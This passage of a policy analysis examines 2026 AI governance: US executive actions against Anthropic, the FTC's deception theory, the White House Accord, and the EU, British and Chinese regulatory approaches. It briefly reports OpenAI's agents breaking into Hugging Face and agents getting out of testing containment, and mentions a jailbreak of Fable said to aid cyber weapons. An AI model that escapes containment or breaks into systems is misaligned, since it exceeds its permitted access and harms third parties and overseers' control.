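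The White House got a quicker result with its letter opposing Utah's frontier AI bill, which the sponsor then withdrew. The letter had no legal force, so nobody could challenge it in court, and Utah's legislature was still free to pass the bill. Such informal pressure probably works best on legislators from the president's own party, such as the bill's sponsor.

### The FTC's theory of deception

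Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC published its proposed policy statement on 1 July, 16 weeks late and hours before a holiday weekend. The statement starts from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that people who use an AI system generally expect accurate answers, so a company that deliberately steers answers away from what they expect may be deceiving them. This may be true even if the company changed the answers to comply with a state law. The state law would then require what federal law forbids, and federal law would prevail.

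The FTC used Colorado's act as its example, although the state had replaced the original version weeks earlier. The commission argued that federal rules override such an act wherever the two conflict, even though Congress never wrote a clause expressly saying so.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy's target as companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives. If disclosure removes the deception, a company could adjust its model as the state requires, tell its users, and obey both laws. The FTC would then have to show instead that the state law obstructs the purpose of the FTC Act, which is harder because many states have long had their own consumer protection laws.

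EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also objected to the disclaimers. It argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the statement is vague enough that officials could use it to pressure developers informally. EPIC (2026) added that the commission hadn't shown how obeying a state law deceives anyone. The statement is guidance and creates no new duty, so a company that wants to test the FTC's theory might have to wait for the agency to bring a case. In the meantime, cautious legal departments may treat the statement as binding.

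### Repealing a predecessor's rules

Executive action on AI developers is easy to reverse because a president can revoke an executive order without the developers' consent, and nobody has a legal right to keep it in force. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

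His administration also abandoned a Biden rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule would have created an export category for model weights. When Commerce wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no ready-made category for it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful use" of the model. On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from federal supply chains. Hegseth issued a formal determination four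 days later, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The government used two statutes on supply-chain security, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
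| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

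Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, granted a preliminary injunction in March (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*), 27 days after the social media posts. The government's actions included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. By August the government had produced its evidence for these actions, and Lin wrote that "the record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith isn't an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation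 Upheld* (2026).

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Under this reading, the government does not need evidence of bad motive, because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product and not why. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy and cut ties only when the company refused a contract term.

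Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, which describe hostile or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary’s demands or risk being designated a national security threat". According to National Law Review, a software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying, or send out updates, might also count as a supply-chain risk under that reading.

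The word "adversary" appears in only one of the statutes, which explains why the courts disagreed over it. Their disagreement over motive is harder to dismiss because both were judging the same dispute. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

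The California ruling removed the broader ban, but in the meantime one valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it.

### Voluntary testing

The government's testing of new models depends mostly on developers' consent. CAISI signed its first two agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements survived the repeal of Biden's order, perhaps because both sides found them useful.

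Trump's order of 2 June 2026 built on this arrangement. According to S&P Global (2026), developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Developers can decline without breaking the law, so nobody had much reason to challenge the order in court. A later president could revoke it at once.

Ten days later Commerce restricted two models by letter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review is after that. Jeffrey Kessler came close to answering at a House hearing in July. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, and he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the June order.

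### The export directive

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person here is mainly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

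The letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed the danger, saying the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Kessler later told the House that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government hasn't published that evaluation.

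The legal basis is clearer. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something that didn't need one before. It had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to China. The letter cites two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation under that act, requires licences where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

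Both authorities fit this use awkwardly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians as well as Russians. The statute and regulations control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter didn't identify that item.

A larger difficulty is whether someone who types a question and gets an answer has received an export, since the user never obtains the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that using software remotely is generally not an export, and the advice is still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the bureau lacked that power.

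Commerce can reasonably reply that access can give away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. With great effort, people can also work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a narrower theory, in which an individual answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon could itself be controlled technology. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards had failed badly.

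The process was also minimal. Kessler said other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans, including Sam Liccardo and Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and who would decide to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

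No court answered such questions. The 2018 act exempts Commerce from the general statute usually used to challenge agency decisions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it withdrew the controls on both models. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

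According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce thus obtained continuing commitments by imposing and then lifting a restriction that might not have survived in court.

At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

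### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police".

The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It resembles the audit duties in the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, but under the accord a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, faces no fine. The accord could still have some effect, because each company can point to the others' signatures when its investors complain about the cost, and breaking a public commitment would embarrass it. That effect also depends on the president's interest, since a successor could stop asking whether the companies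 had kept their promises.

The table compares the main tools. Dates run from the announcement or order that started each one.

| Tool | How fast it worked | Who could challenge it | How a successor could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order | At once | Practically nobody | By issuing a new order |
| Suits against state laws | 134 days to the first intervention | The state, as defendant | By dropping the suits. A final judgment would remain |
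| Broadband condition | 90 days allowed for the notice | States that lose money | By issuing a new notice |
| FTC policy statement | 202 days to a proposal | Probably a company, once the FTC brings a case | A new majority on the commission could withdraw it |
| Letter to Utah | The bill died that session | Nobody | Nothing to reverse. Utah can pass the bill |
| Supply-chain designation | Four days to the formal determination | Anthropic, in two courts | By withdrawing it. The D.C. Circuit's reading would remain |
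| June testing order | Depends on developers' consent | Practically nobody, while it stays voluntary | By issuing a new order |
| Export directive | The same evening | Anthropic and its customers, on narrow grounds | By letter, as Lutnick did after 18 days |
| White House Accord | The signature took effect at once; the promises depend on the companies | Nobody | By ignoring it |

### Emergencies and disfavoured companies

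Supporters of broad executive power argue that the government must act on some dangers before a hearing can be held. If a public model were helping people break into hospitals or power stations, a rule that took a year to write would come too late to help. A public argument about a jailbreak could also teach attackers how to use it. Judges have accepted versions of this reasoning. In April the D.C. Circuit, as quoted by MeriTalk, contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict". In September it held that the Pentagon could give Anthropic a chance to respond after the exclusion instead of before it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe model if a statute sets a fair and transparent process.

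The case for speed is stronger for the export directive than for the designation. Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" in removing Claude, yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to do it. Replacing software on military systems takes time, so the delay doesn't disprove the urgency, but it left enough time for a quick hearing. Even a real emergency justifies only postponing review until after the government acts. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, and War on the Rocks proposes that restrictions should lapse if the government doesn't get its findings independently checked in time.

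Critics fear that officials will use the same freedom against companies they dislike. EFF says the government has repeatedly singled out Anthropic. Seventeen former national security officials who served under presidents of both parties told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". Their main evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, is that Hegseth announced his decision before the review that was supposed to justify it. The officials also warned that developers will build fewer safeguards if they can lose government work over them.

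The evidence that the government meant to punish Anthropic is stronger for the Pentagon's broad ban than for the export directive. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it hardly explains a ban on contractors using Claude for unrelated civilian work. The directive, by contrast, followed a specific report about one model, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model. But OpenAI only received a request, while Anthropic was given an order after it had, according to Sacks, refused a request. Hegseth also cited the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, which gave people an obvious reason to suspect the government's motive.

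Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to resolve. Commerce has published no test that a developer could apply to its own model before release, so a company can't know whether it is safe from an order, and outsiders can't tell a justified order from a vindictive one. A sensible developer will therefore stay on good terms with whoever is in office. That gives the president influence over companies that never receive a letter, and courts have no order to review when a company gives way in advance.

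## Policymaking habits in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China

When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used a kind of letter it had often sent to stop chip sales. European legislators covered the same developers in one long regulation. British ministers asked them to volunteer their models for testing, and Chinese regulators required Chinese developers to register before serving the public. The governments differ in whose agreement they need and in their interests, since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. Habit may explain some of the policy differences that these two factors do not.

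### National policy styles

Political scientists call such habits policy styles. *Policy Styles in Western Europe* (1982), edited by Jeremy Richardson, sorted governments by whether they anticipate problems or react to them, and by whether they seek agreement with organised groups or impose decisions. Britain's constitution lets a parliamentary majority impose almost anything, yet Richardson and his colleague Grant Jordan found that officials mostly negotiated with the groups their decisions affected.

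David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors bargained with factories over what was practicable and seldom prosecuted, while American officials wrote detailed rules and fought businesses over them in court. Vogel concluded that the two countries had controlled pollution about equally well despite these different methods.

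More recently, Howlett and Tosun have argued that a government's institutions generate the routines that make up its style. This makes it harder to separate the effects of institutions from those of habit, because a habit may be what an institution produces after a few decades. The two can be distinguished when one changes and the other doesn't, or when officials routinely leave a power unused.

Critics can object that "style" merely relabels the outcome. If Britain's preference for voluntary methods is inferred from its lack of a frontier AI statute, that preference cannot explain why it has no statute. An IPPA conference panel chaired by two specialists in the concept, Howlett and Tosun, *Policy Styles in Theory and Practice*, called it "under-developed both theoretically and empirically". Gary Freeman argued in 1985 that policymaking varies more between subjects than between countries,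 in which case a national style would be mostly an average across subjects. For AI, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style*, by Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, lists several other possible reasons why European and American rules differ: the economic rivalry of large digital powers, pressure groups, attitudes to risk and the structure of federalism.

Evidence of a habit therefore has to come from outside the decision under study. If a government has a habit of using a particular tool, it should use that tool on quite different problems and keep using it after a change of party. The strongest evidence is a case where officials use the usual tool even though it fits the problem badly, because a good fit would explain the choice without any habit. If the government readily uses a different tool on a similar problem, the supposed habit is narrower than its proponents claim or doesn't exist.

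### Adversarial legalism in the United States

Robert Kagan, a political scientist at Berkeley, named the American style of policymaking "adversarial legalism." In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, he defines it as making policy, carrying it out or settling disputes through legal contests that the parties and their lawyers dominate. He contrasts it with "bureaucratic legalism," a more hierarchical process in which judges have more control.

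One of Kagan's cases is a long fight over dredging the harbour at Oakland, California. Agencies disagreed about which plans were acceptable, and one court would overturn what another had approved. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes the root problem in his study as a lack of legitimate authority, because no single political, bureaucratic or expert body had both the power and the trust to settle the matter.

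The lawsuits over Colorado's AI Act and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fit this description, and a Florida case may fit it even better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Florida, as part of a child-safety lawsuit, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The law firm TLT (2026) calls the restrictions unprecedented. A judge could impose a condition on OpenAI that Congress has not imposed on any company. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

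Americans used lawsuits this way long before AI. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies, which agreed to restrict their advertising, and Congress didn't give a federal agency broad authority over cigarettes until 2009. This is decent evidence of a habit, but the habit is hard to separate from American institutions. Florida's attorney general can sue OpenAI without asking Congress, the president or any other state, and Kagan himself attributed the Oakland dispute to institutions.

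Adversarial legalism also describes only part of American AI policy. Commerce's export directive was extremely hierarchical, and members of Congress often turn to technical guidance. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Lawsuits more typically come after somebody else has acted.

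### The European Union's AI Act, stage by stage

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law, so it could have blocked an AI law by proposing nothing. It published a draft in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, then both had to approve it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Four governments can block a law in the Council if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. These three represented about 47%, so any fourth government would have been enough. The final text kept binding duties but left much of the detail to a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

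The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

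The code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it under the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and published it in July 2025, ten weeks late. Companies could slow the drafting by objecting, but they couldn't stop it, because the act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code wasn't ready. Meta refused to sign, but it must still show in some other way that it meets the duties in the act, whereas a company that left the White House Accord would have no further obligations under it.

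High-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and border control, are regulated differently. A frontier model comes under these rules when someone builds it into such a system. The act sets general requirements, and two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the requirements. Neither body can veto anything, but they missed their deadline of April 2025. National governments also fell behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to set up enforcement authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report.

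Legislators responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the duties for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Legal 500 reports that the recitals give the late standards and the slow national authorities as the reasons. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, so the unfinished work may have been partly an excuse. Still, bodies that had no power to block the law delayed it by not finishing their work.

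The Omnibus needed the agreement of the same three institutions as the original act, yet it passed about eight months after the Commission proposed it. Without agreement, companies would have had duties but no standards to follow, and the prospect of a bad outcome tends to speed up negotiations. The legislators set fixed dates for the duties instead of waiting for the standards. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway unless all three institutions agree to another delay.

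The postponement didn't affect the duties on frontier models, and the Omnibus added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool can fall under the ban if users can easily produce such material with it and its safeguards are inadequate.

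### Enforcing the European rules on frontier models

The AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself, so a slow national authority can't delay a case against OpenAI or Google. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine under the Illinois frontier act.

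The office may lack the people to use these powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

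Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. After a meeting of its scientific advisers in October, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents their agents had caused. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes a dispute over whether the office has jurisdiction. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market, and the agents in some of these incidents were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

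Under that reading, the office could act after an escape but could not inspect the containment beforehand, when inspection would help most. A company could also challenge that reading in the EU courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine. The courts and the Commission's caution are therefore the main remaining obstacles to enforcement against a frontier developer.

Since 1985 the EU has regulated toys, machinery and other goods by setting general safety requirements in legislation and leaving private bodies to write the standards. The 2021 draft of the AI Act applied the same method to AI. It had no specific duties for general-purpose models, whose safety can't be judged against a single intended use, and legislators had to add these duties after ChatGPT appeared. The EU's use of a familiar method that fitted the problem badly is good evidence of habit. Institutions mattered too. The EU has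 a small budget and its firmest legal authority concerns the single market, which probably pushed it towards some kind of regulation, while habit led it to use the product-safety format.

### Britain: few veto points and no frontier statute

Britain has few veto points, but that has not been enough to produce a frontier AI law. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it doesn't vote down those that carry out the governing party's manifesto promises. No court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the party then won a large majority. The government had not introduced the bill by early December 2026, when Andy Burnham was Labour's second prime minister since that election. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play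 Catch Up* describes a private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit superintelligence, but the government doesn't support it and such bills rarely become law.

Britain relies on voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than a hundred technical experts. AISI has a larger team than the EU's evaluation unit but none of that unit's powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but identifies ten gaps around it. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about safety.

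Existing regulators cover some of the rest. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how financial firms are preparing for models that can find software flaws, and warned that flaws are being discovered faster than many firms can respond. It supervises the firms that use these models or are attacked with them, but has no general authority over the laboratories that train them.

The Commons committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the proposed regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so opposition from the government's own backbenchers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

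The British approach fits Vogel's account. A Conservative government chose voluntary testing and existing regulators in 2023, and two Labour prime ministers have kept both, which suggests that the habit doesn't depend on which party governs. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defends the approach by recalling that early laws protecting child workers achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833 (Narayan, 2026). He argues from this that laws need expert institutions behind them. The example supports his critics equally well, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI can't require developers to give it access to a model.

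However, British governments readily legislate on neighbouring problems, which weakens the case for a national habit. The Online Safety Act of 2023 put binding duties on the big American platforms. In the speech, Narayan also takes credit for a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. If a habit explains the missing frontier law, it must be specific to frontier AI. Officials have worked with frontier developers only since 2023, which is too short a time to distinguish a habit from a policy that ministers prefer.

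They have economic reasons to prefer it. Narayan's September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), discusses growth and scientific opportunity before the summer's incidents. HM Treasury promises chip design, a centre of excellence and support for home-grown companies in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Ministers may also worry that developers would withhold their best models from a strict country of 69 million people. The EU, with 450 million people, can take that risk more easily.

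Diplomacy also gives Britain a reason to delay legislation. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the promised bill to stay in step with the Trump administration. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, groups Britain with "middle powers" that depend on foreign companies and favour soft law and international agreement. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. A strict British statute might irritate the American government, whose signature he needs, but it might also make his request more credible, since Britain would be asking others to accept only what it had already accepted.

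Narayan gave a different reason in the autumn, saying that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also doesn't address dangerous models trained in California and sold in London.

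The government has left itself room to change course. In a letter to the Commons committee in September, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for the reporting of serious AI incidents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Unlike sponsors in Congress, a British government with a majority can easily get a separate bill to a vote, so convenience is the more likely reason for using a larger one. According to Woollacott's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the October plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers.

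AI seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office in July, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", days after a cyberattack on the welfare department that he said had involved AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces an AI Cabinet Committee chaired by Burnham, calls for international guardrails and asks developers to be transparent, but it mentions no frontier AI bill.

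This is consistent with the theory of veto players, since a government that likes the status quo will keep it however few people could block a change. But Britain's example weakens the inference that Congress would have passed a frontier law by now if fewer people could block one. When a government can decide alone, the result depends heavily on what its leader wants and notices.

### China: central direction and competing ministries

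China's Communist Party leadership can overrule any ministry, court or legislature, so on paper it faces the fewest veto points of the four. CERRE finds that the state strongly controls private firms, which are in effect subordinate to its aims, and that Chinese AI policy has been consistent since a 2017 national plan.

*Policy Making in China* (1988), by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, examines large energy decisions, including offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam, and finds that authority below the top leadership was divided. Ministries and provinces often held the same rank, so neither could give the other orders, and a project needed agreement among many of them unless the top leaders intervened. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. Even an agency without a formal veto can stall a decision by withholding cooperation that the others need.

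China's 2023 rules on generative AI look like a product of this bargaining. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, published a strict draft in April under its own name. The draft covered research as well as public services and made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Six other bodies, including the ministries for industry and for science, joined the CAC in issuing the final version in July, only about three months later. It exempted research that doesn't serve the public, required only that companies take effective measures to improve their data, and added support for innovation. The CAC had also received public comments, and China's economy was weak, so bargaining between ministries may not fully explain the softer text.

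Chinese regulators have mostly written narrow rules one at a time, covering recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023, public chatbots that August, and labels on AI-generated content in 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a comprehensive AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but none has followed. Narrow rules suit a divided bureaucracy because ministries can issue them without the legislature and need to settle only one dispute at a time. They also resemble an older habit among Chinese governments of trying out economic reforms in a few places, or under provisional rules, before making them general. The chatbot rules are also officially provisional, with the title "interim measures". As in the United States, institutions and habit favour the same tool, so we can't tell from its use which matters more.

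The published rules bind a frontier developer mainly when it offers a service to the public. If the service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot clearly can, the company must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Many of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination and privacy. Companies must also use lawful training data, remove illegal content and label what their models generate.

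None of these Chinese rules sets a training-compute threshold or a general duty to test for weapons development or loss of control before using a model internally. A national safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. Chinese developers need official clearance for a public chatbot and American developers do not, but Californian law sets stricter requirements for developers' plans for catastrophic risk. The Chinese state probably has more power than the published rules set out. Officials can summon a company's managers or tell it to withdraw a product, and a Chinese company has little chance of winning in court as Anthropic did in California.

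### The four systems in December 2026

The table covers rules aimed at frontier developers and leaves out general laws on matters such as fraud and privacy.

| | Veto points for a new law | Habitual tool | Binding frontier duties | Last major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Committees, both chambers, 60 Senate votes and the president; courts afterwards | Lawsuits and voluntary technical guidance | No comprehensive federal duties. California requires safety frameworks and incident reports; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 | Illinois enacted S.B. 315 in July 2026. The White House Accord of September is voluntary |
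| European Union | The Commission, Parliament, and four or more governments with over 35% of the population; courts afterwards | Single-market regulation, with codes and standards for the detail | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after the Omnibus postponed high-risk duties |
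| Britain | The cabinet and its Commons majority; the Lords can delay | Voluntary testing and existing regulators | None specific to frontier models | Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee in November 2026, with no new duties |
| China | The party leadership; in practice, also ministries whose cooperation others need | Narrow rules, often provisional | Security assessment and registration for public services, content controls and labels; no general duty on catastrophic risk | An amended Cybersecurity Law added a general clause on AI in January 2026 |

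## How far lawmaking lags behind AI progress

The European Union took more than five years to go from a draft AI law to the power to fine the developer of a general-purpose model. California took just under two years to go from its first frontier AI bill to a binding duty. Legislators chose part of each gap on purpose, to give companies time to prepare. A single ruler might have done the same, so that part may not be due to the number of people who have to agree, which critics of slow government often blame for such gaps.

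### Dates and delays

The dates for S.B. 1047 in the table come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a wiki entry on the bill.

| | Introduced | Passed | Signed | First binding duty | First enforcement power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 21 April 2021, in a draft without these rules | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
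| California S.B. 1047 | 7 February 2024 | 29 August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None | None |
| California S.B. 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
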